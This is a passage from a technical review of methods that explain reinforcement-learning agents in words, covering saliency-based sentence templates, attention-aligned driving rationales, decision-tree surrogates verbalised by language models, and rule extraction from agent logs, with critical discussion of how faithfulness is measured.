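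The maps are not much help to untrained viewers either. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, asked 40 people to predict Ms Pac-Man's next move after watching a short video. Those also given object saliency maps were right 58.0 per cent of the time and those given ordinary screenshots 56.5 per cent, which is not a significant difference. The maps did help in some cases, such as a clip where 75 per cent of the screenshot group expected Ms Pac-Man to go left for a cherry, while 60 per cent of the map group correctly expected her to continue down towards some dots. Iyer and colleagues suggested turning the maps into sentences.

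### From ranked objects to a sentence

Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation of Reinforcement Learning Model in Dynamic Multi-Agent System*, built such a system for Ms Pac-Man. It ranks the objects by their saliency scores and fills in a sentence template according to fixed rules:

- **Priority.** Ghosts come first, followed by edible ghosts, cherries, pellets and dots.
- **Length.** The sentence names at most four objects, all within a set distance of Ms Pac-Man, and no more than one of them can be a dot.
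- **Contrary actions.** The rules assume that Ms Pac-Man should approach food and avoid ghosts. If she does both at once, such as approaching a dot and a ghost, the system gives the dot as the reason and the ghost as a consequence.

In one example, the system generates an explanation that Ms Pac-Man moved up to eat a dot, followed by "as a result, the pacman is approaching the 2 ghosts". If nothing nearby fits the expected pattern, it generates no explanation. It could explain fewer than a quarter of the frames in each game.

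The saliency scores give these sentences some connection to the network, but the rules weaken it. The network's values may show that a dot made an action more attractive, but the phrase "to eat the dot" comes from the template. The system also keeps an object only if it influences the action's value in the expected direction, so food must raise the value and a ghost must lower it. If the network had mistaken a dangerous ghost for an edible one, the ghost might raise the value of moving towards it. The system would then leave the ghost out of the explanation, although it was the most useful thing to report.

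To cover the remaining frames, Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on about 19,000 of the rule-based sentences. The network can write about any frame, but there was no reference sentence to check it against for frames the rules did not explain. Even when there was a reference sentence, the two systems could disagree about basic facts. For one frame, the rule-based system wrote that Ms Pac-Man was moving up, and the network wrote that she was moving left.

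The researchers then asked people online to rate from 1 to 7 how appropriately the explanations accounted for Ms Pac-Man's moves. After removing abnormal responses, they had 150 participants, half for each system. The rule-based sentences averaged 5.11, against 4.89 for saliency maps alone, and the trained network's sentences averaged 5.08, against 4.93. Both differences were statistically significant but small, and participants who rated a sentence also saw the map. The ratings show that people like having a sentence, but they don't measure whether the sentence was true.

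### Linking the text to the driving network's attention

Driving scenes are harder to edit than Ms Pac-Man, so Kim and colleagues, whose dataset of driving explanations appeared earlier, tried to connect the text to the network in another way. Their driving network divides each image into 240 regions and uses *attention* to give each region a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. It multiplies each region's features by its weight and combines the results to predict the car's acceleration and change of course, so a region with a weight near zero contributes very little.

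A second network writes the text, such as "the car slows down because the light is red". It receives the predicted acceleration and change of course, so it has information about the action it must explain. Kim and colleagues compared three versions:

- With *strong alignment*, the text network works directly from the driving network's weighted features.
- With *weak alignment*, the text network computes its own weights, and training penalises it when they differ from the driving network's.
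- The *rationalising* version also computes its own weights, but without a penalty, so it is free to base its reason on parts of the image that the driving network largely ignored.

If $\alpha^c_i$ is the driving network's weight for region $i$ and $\alpha^j_i$ is the text network's, the penalty for weak alignment is proportional to

$$\sum_i \alpha^c_i \log\frac{\alpha^c_i}{\alpha^j_i}.$$

The measure of difference between the two sets of weights is zero when they are identical and large when the text network gives little weight to a region that the driving network weighted heavily. In one example, the driving network gave high weight to the vehicle ahead. The aligned versions wrote that the car in front was moving slowly, while the rationalising version wrote that the car was turning right.

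Kim and colleagues trained and tested the text network on their BDD-X dataset, which contains 77 hours of driving in clips of about 40 seconds. They used standard scores for machine-written text to compare the generated reasons with those the workers had typed. Three people also rated the reasons for 250 randomly selected stretches of video, and a reason counted as correct if at least two judges accepted it.

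| Version | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr-D | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalising | 6.5 | 12.0 | 62.0 | 64.0% |
| Strong alignment | 7.1 | 12.2 | 66.1 | 62.4% |
| Weak alignment | 7.3 | 12.2 | 69.5 | 66.0% |

The evidence for alignment is weaker than it looks in the table. In the judges' ratings, weak alignment beat rationalisation by two percentage points, or five videos out of 250, which could easily be chance. Strong alignment, which has the closest link to the driving network, did worst. Kim and colleagues suggest that the driving network also attends to places where a stop sign might have been, which could cause errors in the text network's output.

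The text scores in the table are also hard to compare because the aligned versions used a driving network trained to concentrate its attention on fewer regions, and the rationalising version did not. When all three used the same ordinary driving network, the CIDEr-D scores were 62.0 for rationalisation, 62.2 for strong alignment and 64.2 for weak alignment. Much of the apparent benefit of alignment may therefore come from the more concentrated attention.

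### What a match with human sentences measures

BLEU-4 counts the sequences of one to four words that a generated sentence shares with a reference sentence. METEOR was also designed to judge translations, while CIDEr gives more weight to distinctive words. These scores can be misleading even about meaning. If the reference is "because the light is red", the sentence "because the light is green" gets a BLEU-4 score of 67 out of 100 because it shares so many word sequences with the reference. "As the signal has turned red" means nearly the same as the reference but scores zero because they share no two-word sequence.

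The main problem is that the reference sentences are guesses by people who watched human drivers, and better measures of meaning would not solve it. Suppose a driving network brakes because of a shadow on the road just before a red light. The explanation "because of a shadow" would be faithful, but it would score badly and the judges would probably mark it wrong, while the false explanation "because the light is red" would do well on every measure. Kim and colleagues are careful to conclude only that alignment makes the explanations more plausible to people. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for models that combine text and images, is less careful and lists BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr among the ways to evaluate faithfulness.

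A generic reason can also score well. Kim and colleagues compared the reasons two workers gave for 165 clips in which both had described the action in identical words, and the CIDEr score was 200.7. When they instead used a reason from a different video with the same action, the score was still 136.7. A car that stops in BDD-X has usually stopped for traffic or a light, so a text network can do fairly well by learning which reasons normally go with each action. *X-Blocks* (2026) sorted the BDD-X explanations by driving situation and found that a few situations, such as following another vehicle and obeying traffic signals, make up much of the dataset, while roundabouts and road closures are rare.

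Alignment also does not guarantee that the text names a cause, because a region can receive attention without affecting the action. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) tested this on an earlier network that predicted steering. The network might attend to bushes, for example, because road signs often stand in that part of an image. Kim and Canny grouped the highlighted areas into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time and checked whether the steering prediction got worse. On two sets of driving videos, blacking out the blob made no significant difference for 62 and 58 per cent of blobs.

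They removed those blobs from the maps they showed to users. The 2018 system left out this filter, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of its attended regions may have no causal effect. It could therefore write a sentence about an object that the driving network attended to but that had no effect on the action.

### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Attention remains popular because the weights are available every time the network runs, with almost no extra computation. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) made the largest comparison of attention with object removal in these driving studies, using more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They tested PlanT 2.0, a driving network that receives a list of objects instead of a camera image, so they could delete an object without leaving a patch. They counted an object as relevant if deleting it changed the planned speed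 by more than 2 metres per second or shifted the planned path by more than 1.5 metres on average. The thresholds had to be that high because reordering the list sometimes changed the plan by nearly as much.

On straight single-lane roads with one relevant object, the best attention method for finding relevant objects found it 98.3 per cent of the time. On straight multi-lane roads with two relevant objects, it found only 48.6 per cent of them. It also often picked out irrelevant objects. Even with the strictest setting, when it picked out a single object on a straight single-lane road, that object was relevant in only 27.9 per cent of cases. The method tended to choose the vehicle directly ahead, whether or not that vehicle was slow enough to matter. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest this is because PlanT learned from a driving program that sets its speed based on the vehicle ahead.

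Some of these false alarms may be objects that did influence the action. The study removed one object at a time, so it would have counted both cars at the T-junction as irrelevant, a problem Lusvarghi and colleagues had described a few months earlier. It would also have missed an object that slowed the car by 1.5 metres per second. Attention is still a poor substitute for removal, but the exact error rates depend on how many objects are removed at once and how large a change in speed counts as an influence.

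One way to avoid the T-junction problem is to test groups of objects or image regions. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) searches for a set of regions that passes two tests on a driving network. The planned path should stay nearly the same when only those regions are visible (sufficiency) and change substantially when they are hidden (necessity). At the T-junction, either car alone would pass the first test but fail the second. The two cars together would pass both tests, so a good search should report both cars. The search adds regions one at a time, which takes much less computation than trying every combination but may miss the best set.

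Other researchers apply similar tests to policies that control robot arms from camera images and written instructions. *GRAF-VLA* (2026) ranks small patches of the image by their estimated influence, then checks the ranking by hiding the top patches. Hiding the top 40 per cent changed the robot's action about 83 per cent as much as hiding the whole image did. That supports the ranking, but 40 per cent of an image usually contains several objects, so another step would be needed to choose which one to name. For driving models that write out their reasons, researchers also erase objects from the camera images. Where a policy takes coordinates as input, they can move an object slightly instead.

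Evaluation has changed less. *DriveBLIP2* (2025) still scores its explanations of driving scenes by their similarity to reference sentences. It also measures how often the object it ranks highest matches the one labelled as critical. This second measure is more specific, but it tests faithfulness only if the label comes from the driving system. In the tests by Lusvarghi and colleagues, the vehicle that stopped to give way had no effect on the planned trajectory, yet a dataset labelled by people marks such a vehicle as important.

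An object detector may also leave out something that strongly influenced an action. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) painted out different parts of the camera image while robot policies carried out simulated tasks. For a policy called $\pi_{0.5}$, hiding the objects it had to handle lowered the success rate most, by 76 percentage points on average. For another, OpenVLA, hiding those objects lowered it by 48 points, but hiding the robot itself lowered it by 69. A robot's own arm rarely appears in its list of detections, so an explanation of OpenVLA's actions based only on that list would usually omit the part of the image the policy depended on most.

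## Can a language model explain an agent it can only watch?

Erasing an object and running the policy again requires access to the policy. A warehouse that leases its robots may have only the log, because the manufacturer doesn't share the policy. Zhang and colleagues designed a method for this situation. It trains a readable copy of the agent, called a surrogate model, finds why the copy would take a given action, and has a language model put that reason into words. Any mistake in the copy can end up in the explanation.

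### Training a copy that people can read

The copy is a *decision tree*, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. For the warehouse robot, one question might be whether a pallet is less than five metres ahead. If so, the next might be whether there is a sign on the left wall. If both answers were yes, the action would be "slow down and pass on the left".

The simplest way to train a tree is to record the agent and fit the tree to the recorded states and actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* why this can go badly once the tree acts for itself. After one mistake the tree may be in a state the agent never visited, where it has no examples to go by and makes more mistakes. If it errs in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the agent's own states, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$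 mistakes over $T$ steps. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a run of 100 steps could contain 100 mistakes instead of one.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which Zhang and colleagues use to train their trees:

1. Record the agent at work and train a tree on the recorded states and actions.
2. Let the tree act, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the agent what it would do in each of those states.
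4. Add the answers to the data, train a new tree on all of it, and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the programmer keeps the tree that does best on test data. Ross and colleagues prove that with enough rounds, one of the trees satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon+O(1),$$

where $J$ is the total cost of a run, $\pi^*$ is the agent and $\hat\pi$ is the tree. Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate of the best possible tree on the states collected, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the agent takes over straight afterwards. As long as the agent can recover quickly from a mistake, the extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the run instead of its square.

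Step 3 requires more than watching the agent. Zhang and colleagues describe their explanations as based only on observed states and actions, but DAgger needs to know what the agent would do in states it would not have reached by itself. Finding that out requires running the policy, which a warehouse with only a log can't do. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version of the method, in which the tree was trained on recorded runs alone. The main results, however, come from trees trained with DAgger.

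### From a path to a sentence

To explain an action, a program runs the state through the tree and lists the answers on the way to that action. This list is the *decision path*. Zhang and colleagues print one for Pac-Man, where the agent receives 13 facts about nearby walls, ghosts and food. The path uses eight of them:

- Food to the north: no
- Food to the west: no
- Food to the south: yes
- Wall to the west: no
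- Wall to the east: yes
- Ghost to the south: no
- Wall to the north: no
- Ghost to the west: no

A human expert wrote an explanation of a path on which Pac-Man moves south, as an example for the language model to imitate. It says that Pac-Man went south because there was food and no ghost there, which made the route a safe way to score points.

The expert picked two of the eight conditions and added a purpose involving safety and the score, neither of which is in the path. The purpose was partly wrong. The paper also prints what appears to be the same situation in full, and there the ghosts are frightened, so a ghost to the south would have been no danger and Pac-Man could have eaten it for points. The expert could not have learned this from the path because the tree did not check whether the ghosts were frightened.

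The language model's prompt describes the task, explains what the path means, gives three worked examples, and ends with the path and action to explain. Only that path and action change from one explanation to the next. The task description also corrects likely misunderstandings. For instance, language models treated rubble as blocking an agent's way, which it doesn't in this task.

In an example from the 2023 version, GPT-4 wrote that a medic agent had moved east to get closer to an unexplored room and seemed to be prioritizing exploration. Paths in this search-and-rescue task can be long. One that Zhang and colleagues print has 32 conditions, most of little interest, such as the medic not being in a particular room. The expert's explanation relies mainly on one condition, the rubble two rooms to the east. The language model therefore has to choose which conditions to mention and how to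 word them, with little in the path to indicate which ones matter.

### One move east, two strategies

The search-and-rescue task takes place in a grid of 20 rooms. An engineer removes rubble, which may hide victims, and a medic rescues the victims. The agents can follow a strategy called Rescue, in which they remove rubble and rescue victims as soon as they find them, or one called Search, in which they explore every room first. The engineer's move east is consistent with either strategy.

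The paths differ even though the moves are the same. The Rescue engineer's path consists mainly of questions about rubble, while the Search engineer's path includes questions about whether rooms have been explored but none about the rubble in view.

The questions missing from the path reveal the agent's strategy. If a state $s'$ has the same answers as $s$ to every question on the path, then $\hat\pi(s')=\hat\pi(s)$, whatever else is different. The Search tree would send the engineer east with or without the rubble, so GPT-4 can infer that the engineer is exploring. The 2023 prompt makes this inference explicit by stating that information missing from the path may not matter to the agent.

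A question that does appear on the path is weaker evidence, because its answer may not affect the action. For example, a tree might branch on whether there is a ghost to the west and have different questions on each branch, but send Pac-Man south either way.

A path can also make the strategy hard to identify. The paper labels the 32-condition path as a Search example, but 11 of its conditions concern rubble and only one concerns exploration. The expert, who did not know the strategy, concluded that the engineer was mainly looking for rubble. If the label is right, the engineer had probably finished exploring, after which a Search agent behaves much like a Rescue agent.

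### What the scores show

Zhang and colleagues explained agents that followed scripts, so that they would know the true reason for each action. Besides search and rescue, they used Pac-Man and BabyAI, a small grid in which an agent has to reach a red ball among other objects. They compared a prompt with the path, one with examples of the agent's states and actions, and one with no information about the agent's behaviour beyond the action itself. The language models GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling wrote the explanations.

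Another model, GPT-4o, then ranked the three explanations of each action against the true reason, using 100 actions per setting. Explanations from the path usually ranked first. In BabyAI, GPT-3.5's explanation from the path ranked best for correctness in 80 per cent of cases. But in Pac-Man, GPT-4's explanation from the path ranked best for correctness in only 32 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent for its explanation without behaviour data. This result contradicts the paper's summary that the path ranked highest in all environments and with all models.

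A human expert also scored GPT-4's search-and-rescue explanations. The table gives the percentage of explanations that named the right strategy. "Near goal" means the agent would reach its goal with its next move, and "ambiguous" means the current move fitted both Search and Rescue. Under a third strategy, Fixed, the agent follows a set route and ignores rubble and victims.

| Strategy and situation | Path | Example states and actions | No behaviour data |
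|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, distant goal | 70 | 75 | 25 |
| Rescue, near goal | 100 | 75 | 90 |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| Search, distant goal | 90 | 40 | 20 |
| Search, near goal | 100 | 70 | 40 |
| Search, ambiguous | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed | 80 | 5 | 0 |

The ambiguous cases are the best evidence for the method. With no behaviour data, GPT-4 scored 70 per cent when the agent followed Rescue and zero when it followed Search. It answered as if the agent were following Rescue in both cases, so the 70 per cent was luck. Adding examples of the agent's behaviour to the prompt did not change this, but adding the path did.

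The path lost in several places:

- For Rescue agents with a distant goal, it scored five points lower than the examples both on the strategy and on the type of goal, such as rubble or a victim. Each figure for Search and Rescue covers 20 cases, so both defeats come down to a single case.
- For Search agents close to their goal, it led GPT-4 to the specific goal in 70 per cent of cases, against 95 per cent with examples and 90 per cent with no behaviour data.
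- When GPT-4 had to predict the next action of a Rescue agent close to its goal, it was right in 40 per cent of cases with the path, 75 per cent with examples and 65 per cent without either. A path contains only what the tree needed for the current action, so it offers little guidance once the agent has reached its goal.
- For Fixed agents, it predicted the next action in 40 per cent of cases, against 65 per cent with examples.

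The results for Fixed agents suggest that prediction is an unreliable test of understanding. GPT-4 detected from the examples that the agent went back and forth between north and south, so it often predicted the next move correctly. But it named the strategy in only 5 per cent of cases and never gave the right reason for the next move.

Even where the path gave the best results, the details were often wrong. For a Search agent with a distant goal, GPT-4 identified the room the agent was heading for in only 25 per cent of cases. Such errors are expected when a path lists several unexplored rooms and the language model has to pick one.

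The path reduced hallucination. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper with the same hand-scored results, reports hallucinations in 0 to 15 per cent of explanations from the path, depending on the strategy and situation, compared with 12 to 60 per cent with no behaviour data. Examples sometimes increased hallucination. For Fixed agents, 57 per cent of explanations contained hallucinations with examples, compared with 30 per cent without them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 made more cautious claims when it had less information. They also ran participant studies, which bear on whether the explanations help people.

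### Newer language models

All four language models are now several generations old, and there seems to be no direct replication with current ones. The closest test is *HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5.4 to turn decision paths into explanations of a robot's behaviour in group conversations. The robot's network decides whom to address and what kind of remark to make. *HiBRIDGE* compared explanations from a single tree for the whole decision with explanations from a series of trees, one for each stage.

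Twenty people watched clips of the robot. They chose the staged explanation in 45 of 80 comparisons and the single-tree explanation in 23. But neither explanation helped them predict what the robot would do. Nigro and colleagues suggest that prediction was hard because several responses were reasonable at any moment. The study did not measure whether GPT-5.4 described the paths accurately, so it doesn't show whether a newer model would beat GPT-4's scores.

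Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, asked newer models about facts that an explanation might rely on, such as which action is best in a given state or whether the goal is still reachable. They compared the models' answers with exact ones computed for seven small tasks. Qwen3.5 passed 85 per cent of the tests and Gemma 4 31B passed 70 per cent, while random answers passed 51 per cent. Qwen3.5 scored 99 per cent on the wolf, goat and cabbage river-crossing puzzle, but only 59 per cent on a job-scheduling task, where random answers scored 53 per cent.

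These tests measure knowledge of the task, not of a particular agent. GPT-4 failed on the Search agents because it expected them to act sensibly. A model better at finding the best action could make the same mistake with more confidence, so it would still need evidence of what the agent does.

### The right action for the wrong reason

Zhang and colleagues' system explains an action only when the tree and the agent choose the same one. This prevents it from justifying an action the agent didn't take, but leaves some actions unexplained. The trees matched 83 to 96 per cent of the agents' actions for Search and Rescue, 100 per cent for Fixed, 78 per cent for Pac-Man and 75 per cent for BabyAI. A quarter of the BabyAI agent's actions would therefore go unexplained, even though that agent follows a script. The unexplained actions probably include many of the unusual ones that people most want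 explained, because a tree learns mainly from ordinary behaviour.

A model can choose the same action as an agent for a different reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive by copying a person. Its camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can match the driver almost perfectly by braking when the light is on, but it then fails on the road because the light is an effect of braking, not a reason for it.

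A model can match an agent's actions more closely while basing its predictions on worse reasons. When de Haan and colleagues displayed the player's previous move on the screen in Pong, the imitating networks matched the player more closely on new examples but scored lower when they played. The researchers also cite a driving experiment in which imitators that received the car's past positions predicted the driver's actions better but had nearly twice as many collisions.

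A tree that copies the warehouse robot could make the same mistake. Since people there usually stand next to pallets, the tree might test for people while the robot responds only to pallets. The two would nearly always agree, and the language model would write that the robot slowed down for a person. DAgger corrects the mistake only if the tree encounters one without the other, and letting the tree drive doesn't change where the people and pallets are.

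De Haan and colleagues choose their questions more deliberately. They train one network that can work from any subset of its inputs, find the states where its actions differ most between subsets, and ask the expert what to do there. This resolved the confusion with far fewer questions than DAgger needed. The same idea could help test a surrogate, but again only if someone can question the agent. The problem remains common. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it "a standing hazard of imitation learning", and *ReShap* (2026) still measures its surrogates' faithfulness by how often they choose the same action as the policy.

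The prompt makes the problem harder to notice because it tells the language model that the agent itself used the features on the path, when the tree used them. In the 2023 example, a user asked why the medic had not considered a victim in a nearby room. GPT-4 suggested that either the observation had missed the victim or the medic had not taken the victim into account. It did not mention that the medic might have considered the victim and the tree did not reproduce this.

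Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a decision tree does not model causes and that their explanations may not reflect how the agent actually decides. They argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful, much as people get by with rough ideas of why a pet does something. That standard is reasonable for someone who wants to know where the robot will go next, but not for an engineer who has to fix the robot after an accident, because a repair based on the tree may leave the real fault in place. An engineer who can run the policy can use the more direct method in *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025), which searches for the smallest changes to a state that alter the agent's own action and so needs no surrogate model such as a decision tree.

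### Fixed sentences for marine vehicles

Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2022) put decision trees into words before Zhang and colleagues did, and without a large language model. In *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States*, they wanted to help operators understand why an underwater vehicle had changed its behaviour. They trained a tree to predict the behaviour from the vehicle's state, then reduced each path through the tree to the behaviour, its cause and the time. If the vehicle swerved, the result might be "obstacle avoidance, obstacle found" with a timestamp.

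For a fuller study, *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues recorded ten simulated missions and trained a decision tree on five features, such as the current objective and whether the vehicle had found an obstacle. The tree predicted which of six behaviours was active with 90 per cent accuracy, about the same as a neural network. In a trial with two real boats on the Charles River in Boston, it reached 99 per cent, though one of the six behaviours never occurred. A rule-based program then wrote the sentences. It can't invent an obstacle the way a language model might, but it can give only the reasons that someone has written rules for.

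Such a program still produces false explanations when the tree is wrong. In one case, a boat had already begun its survey, but the feature that tracks its progress had not changed. The tree classified the boat as still in transit, so the program wrote that the boat was "moving towards the objective area to perform a survey". The check that Zhang and colleagues use would have blocked this sentence, because the tree's output did not match what the boat was doing.

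Gavriilidis and colleagues also calculated Shapley values for the tree's predictions, and these did not always match the features on the decision path. When the tree correctly recognised a survey, it used only the boat's progress, but the Shapley values also assigned importance to the current objective and to whether the objective had changed. The path and the Shapley values both describe the same tree, so even a fully readable model has no single list of the features that mattered.

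The researchers attribute many of the tree's errors to missing information about the vehicle's internal state. A tree can only test features that someone has named and recorded. The boats' software supplied these features, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments the games did. Their method can't work directly from images, so for an agent with a camera, a detector would first have to turn each frame into a list of objects. If the agent responds to something the detector has no label for, the tree will probably test for whatever labeled object is most often near it, and the language model will give that object as the reason.

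## How are rules found in an agent's records, and how can their wording be checked?

A decision path explains one action in one state. A shift supervisor is more likely to ask the warehouse robot, "When do you stop?", and the answer is a behavioural rule that covers many frames of the record. Several later systems build on a method for answering such questions that Hayes and Shah (2017) introduced in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*. They wanted people who work beside a robot to question it and diagnose faults without reading its control code. They applied the method to controllers written as conditional logic and to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, including neural networks.

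### Yes-or-no facts and the shortest formula

Autonomous Policy Explanation, or APE, turns each recorded state into answers to yes-or-no questions called *predicates*, such as "Is a pallet ahead?" A person must write a small function for each predicate and choose its wording. To answer "When do you stop?", the program collects every combination of answers that occurred when the robot stopped. It then looks for the shortest logical formula that covers them and puts that formula into a sentence template.

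Suppose the predicates are "pallet ahead", "person in view" and "box in gripper", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The robot stopped in the states 100, 101, 110 and 111. The first two differ only in the last digit, so the box makes no difference there, and the program merges them into 10–. It merges the other two into 11– in the same way. These results differ only in the second digit, so the program merges them into 1––, and the answer is "I stop when a pallet is ahead." This procedure is the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard way to simplify logical formulas.

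The computation needed to find rules grows very fast with the number of predicates. A condition can require each predicate to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, so $n$ predicates allow $3^n$ conditions. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives the algorithm's computational complexity as $3^n/n$. That is about 5,900 for 10 predicates, 174 million for 20 and 7 trillion for 30. One of the paper's test cases has five features, and sorting each into six levels would take 30 yes-or-no predicates.

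APE also doesn't account for how often a combination occurred. If the warehouse robot once stopped in an empty aisle because someone pressed the emergency button, that stop counts as much as a hundred stops for pallets. Once every combination has occurred with an action, the shortest formula is "always", which explains nothing. Terra and colleagues had this problem in two of their four test environments, where APE produced no explanation.

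### Counting the frequent conditions

The replacement method works from frequencies. It first needs thresholds for words like "near" and "high". For each feature, the program trains a small decision tree to predict the agent's action from that feature alone, and uses the points where the tree splits as thresholds. If the robot mostly stops for people closer than four metres and drives past the rest, the tree will split at about four metres. The median is a simpler choice, but it may fall within a group of nearly identical frames and label half of them "near" and half "far". Thresholds from trees matched the agent's actions better than medians in all four environments. The largest gain was in LunarLander, a simulated Moon landing, where the share of matching actions rose from 34 to 49 per cent.

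A tree that receives only one feature can't find a threshold that depends on another. Suppose the robot stops whenever it is less than two seconds from an obstacle. The stopping distance then depends on speed, and rules about "near" and "fast" can only approximate the slanted boundary with a staircase. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, proves that the number of rules needed for such a boundary grows at least in proportion to $B^{d-1}$, where $B$ is the number of levels per feature and $d$ is the number of features. With ten levels and four features, that is on the order of a thousand rules for a boundary a person can describe in one short sentence.

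Once the thresholds are set, Terra and colleagues' program replaces each measurement with a level between −1 and 1, so "near", "medium" and "far" might become −1, 0 and 1. The k-means clustering algorithm then groups similar frames. In each group, the program keeps the most common combinations of levels until they cover a chosen share of the frames, usually 70 per cent, and discards the rest. The group's condition includes a feature only if its level is the same in every combination kept. If a person is near in all of them but the gripper holds a box in only some, the condition includes the person but not the box. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of predicates instead of exponentially.

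Discarding rare frames raised the program's average F1 score from 43 to 54. F1 combines the share of predictions of an action that are right with the share of the action's instances that the rules find. However, discarding rare frames also means that the explanation may leave out an unusual stop.

The sentence is built from a template that joins features with "and" and conditions with "or". One sample answer explains when an agent tilts a phone mast's antenna upwards. Its first condition lists levels for interference, signal quality, signal strength, throughput and the current tilt, followed by "19.31%". The second covers the same five features, followed by "4.22%". The answer includes more conditions after these, but doesn't define the percentages.

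Terra and colleagues use a language model only to turn the user's question into a database query. They tried using DeepSeek-14B, DeepSeek-32B and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct to put the filtered data into words, but the models "discarded a fraction of the information" and presented some of the rest badly. The paper gives no error rates. Current models would probably omit less, but a template always includes everything its designer specified.

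### Turning the sentences back into rules

If a robot reports that it stops when a pedestrian is near, people will expect it to stop the next time one is near. Terra and colleagues test such expectations with a program that turns each condition into a rule that predicts an action, so that they can compare the predictions with what the agent did. But the same condition can appear under two actions, so each rule needs a weight to settle the conflict.

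Suppose the record has 1,000 frames:

| | Robot stopped | Robot not stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian within 10 m | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| No pedestrian within 10 m | 50 | 770 | 820 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Let $N_a$ be the number of frames with the action, $N_c$ the number with the condition, $N_{ca}$ the number with both and $N$ the total. Terra and colleagues tested four weights:

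$$w_1=\frac{N_{ca}}{N_a}=\frac{150}{200}=0.75 \qquad w_2=\frac{N_{ca}}{N_c}=\frac{150}{180}\approx 0.83$$

$$w_3=\frac{N_{ca}}{N}=\frac{150}{1000}=0.15 \qquad w_4=w_1\times w_3=0.1125$$

The rule covers 75 per cent of the stops ($w_1$). Of the frames with a pedestrian nearby, 83 per cent are stops ($w_2$). Frames with both a stop and a nearby pedestrian make up 15 per cent of the record ($w_3$). The combined weight $w_4$ is higher for rules that are common and cover a large share of the frames in which their action occurs.

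The choice of weight matters when actions differ in frequency. Suppose the robot was reversing in the 30 other pedestrian frames and never reversed at any other time. The condition then holds whenever the robot reverses, so $w_1$ is 1 for reversing and only 0.75 for stopping. The rules would predict that the robot reverses whenever a pedestrian is near, although it stopped five times as often in those frames. With $w_2$, the weights are 0.17 for reversing and 0.83 for stopping, so the rules correctly predict stopping. In the experiments, predictions using $w_2$ matched 68 per cent of actions on average, compared with 60 per cent for $w_1$ and 67 per cent for the other two weights, so Terra and colleagues used $w_2$ from then on.

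English wording tends to hide this distinction. "The robot stops when a pedestrian is within 10 metres" could mean that it stops whenever a pedestrian is that close, which is true in 83 per cent of cases, or that it stops only then, which is true of 75 per cent of stops. The other 50 stops happened with no pedestrian within 10 metres, so they need a different explanation.

None of the four weights shows whether the pedestrian makes any difference. Checking that requires the frames without a pedestrian, where the robot was stopped only 6 per cent of the time (50 of 820), far less often than in frames with one. This comparison is needed because a robot that is parked for 83 per cent of its shift would have a $w_2$ of about 0.83 for almost any condition, including "the lights are on".

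Counting frames can also make the evidence look stronger than it is, so counting separate stops would be safer. At ten frames a second, 1,000 frames last 100 seconds, and the 150 stopped frames with a pedestrian could all come from a single 15-second wait.

For each action, the program adds up the weights of the matching conditions, then takes the action with the highest sum. If no condition matches, it uses the nearest one. This fallback lets the program always choose an action, but it means that some decisions are attributed to sentences that don't describe them. In LunarLander, with thresholds at the median, 28 per cent of the recorded states matched no condition.

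### How well the rules matched and performed

Terra and colleagues recorded trained neural-network agents for 10,000 steps in each of three games and in a simulation of mobile phone base stations. In Cart-Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In the base station simulation, agents tilt the antennas of seven stations serving 10,000 simulated users, and the reward depends on signal strength and quality.

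When each feature had two levels and the thresholds came from trees, the rules matched 74 per cent of the agent's actions in Cart-Pole, 49 per cent in LunarLander, 82 per cent in MountainCar and 78 per cent in the telecom case. The F1 scores, in the same order, were 73, 36, 60 and 56.

The researchers then used the rules to choose actions in the games. This earned only about 15 per cent of the highest score in Cart-Pole and a negative average reward in LunarLander. Cart-Pole has only two actions, so random guessing would match about half of the agent's choices, which makes the rules' 74 per cent match less impressive than it sounds. Terra and colleagues also point out that a few wrong actions in critical states can ruin a whole episode.

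In MountainCar, the car did reach the top when controlled by the rules, at least in some episodes. With five levels per feature, the rules matched 92 per cent of the agent's actions. Further adjusting the thresholds raised this to 94 per cent and improved the average reward from −69 to −63. On the paper's scale, −100 means failure and a score closer to zero means a faster climb.

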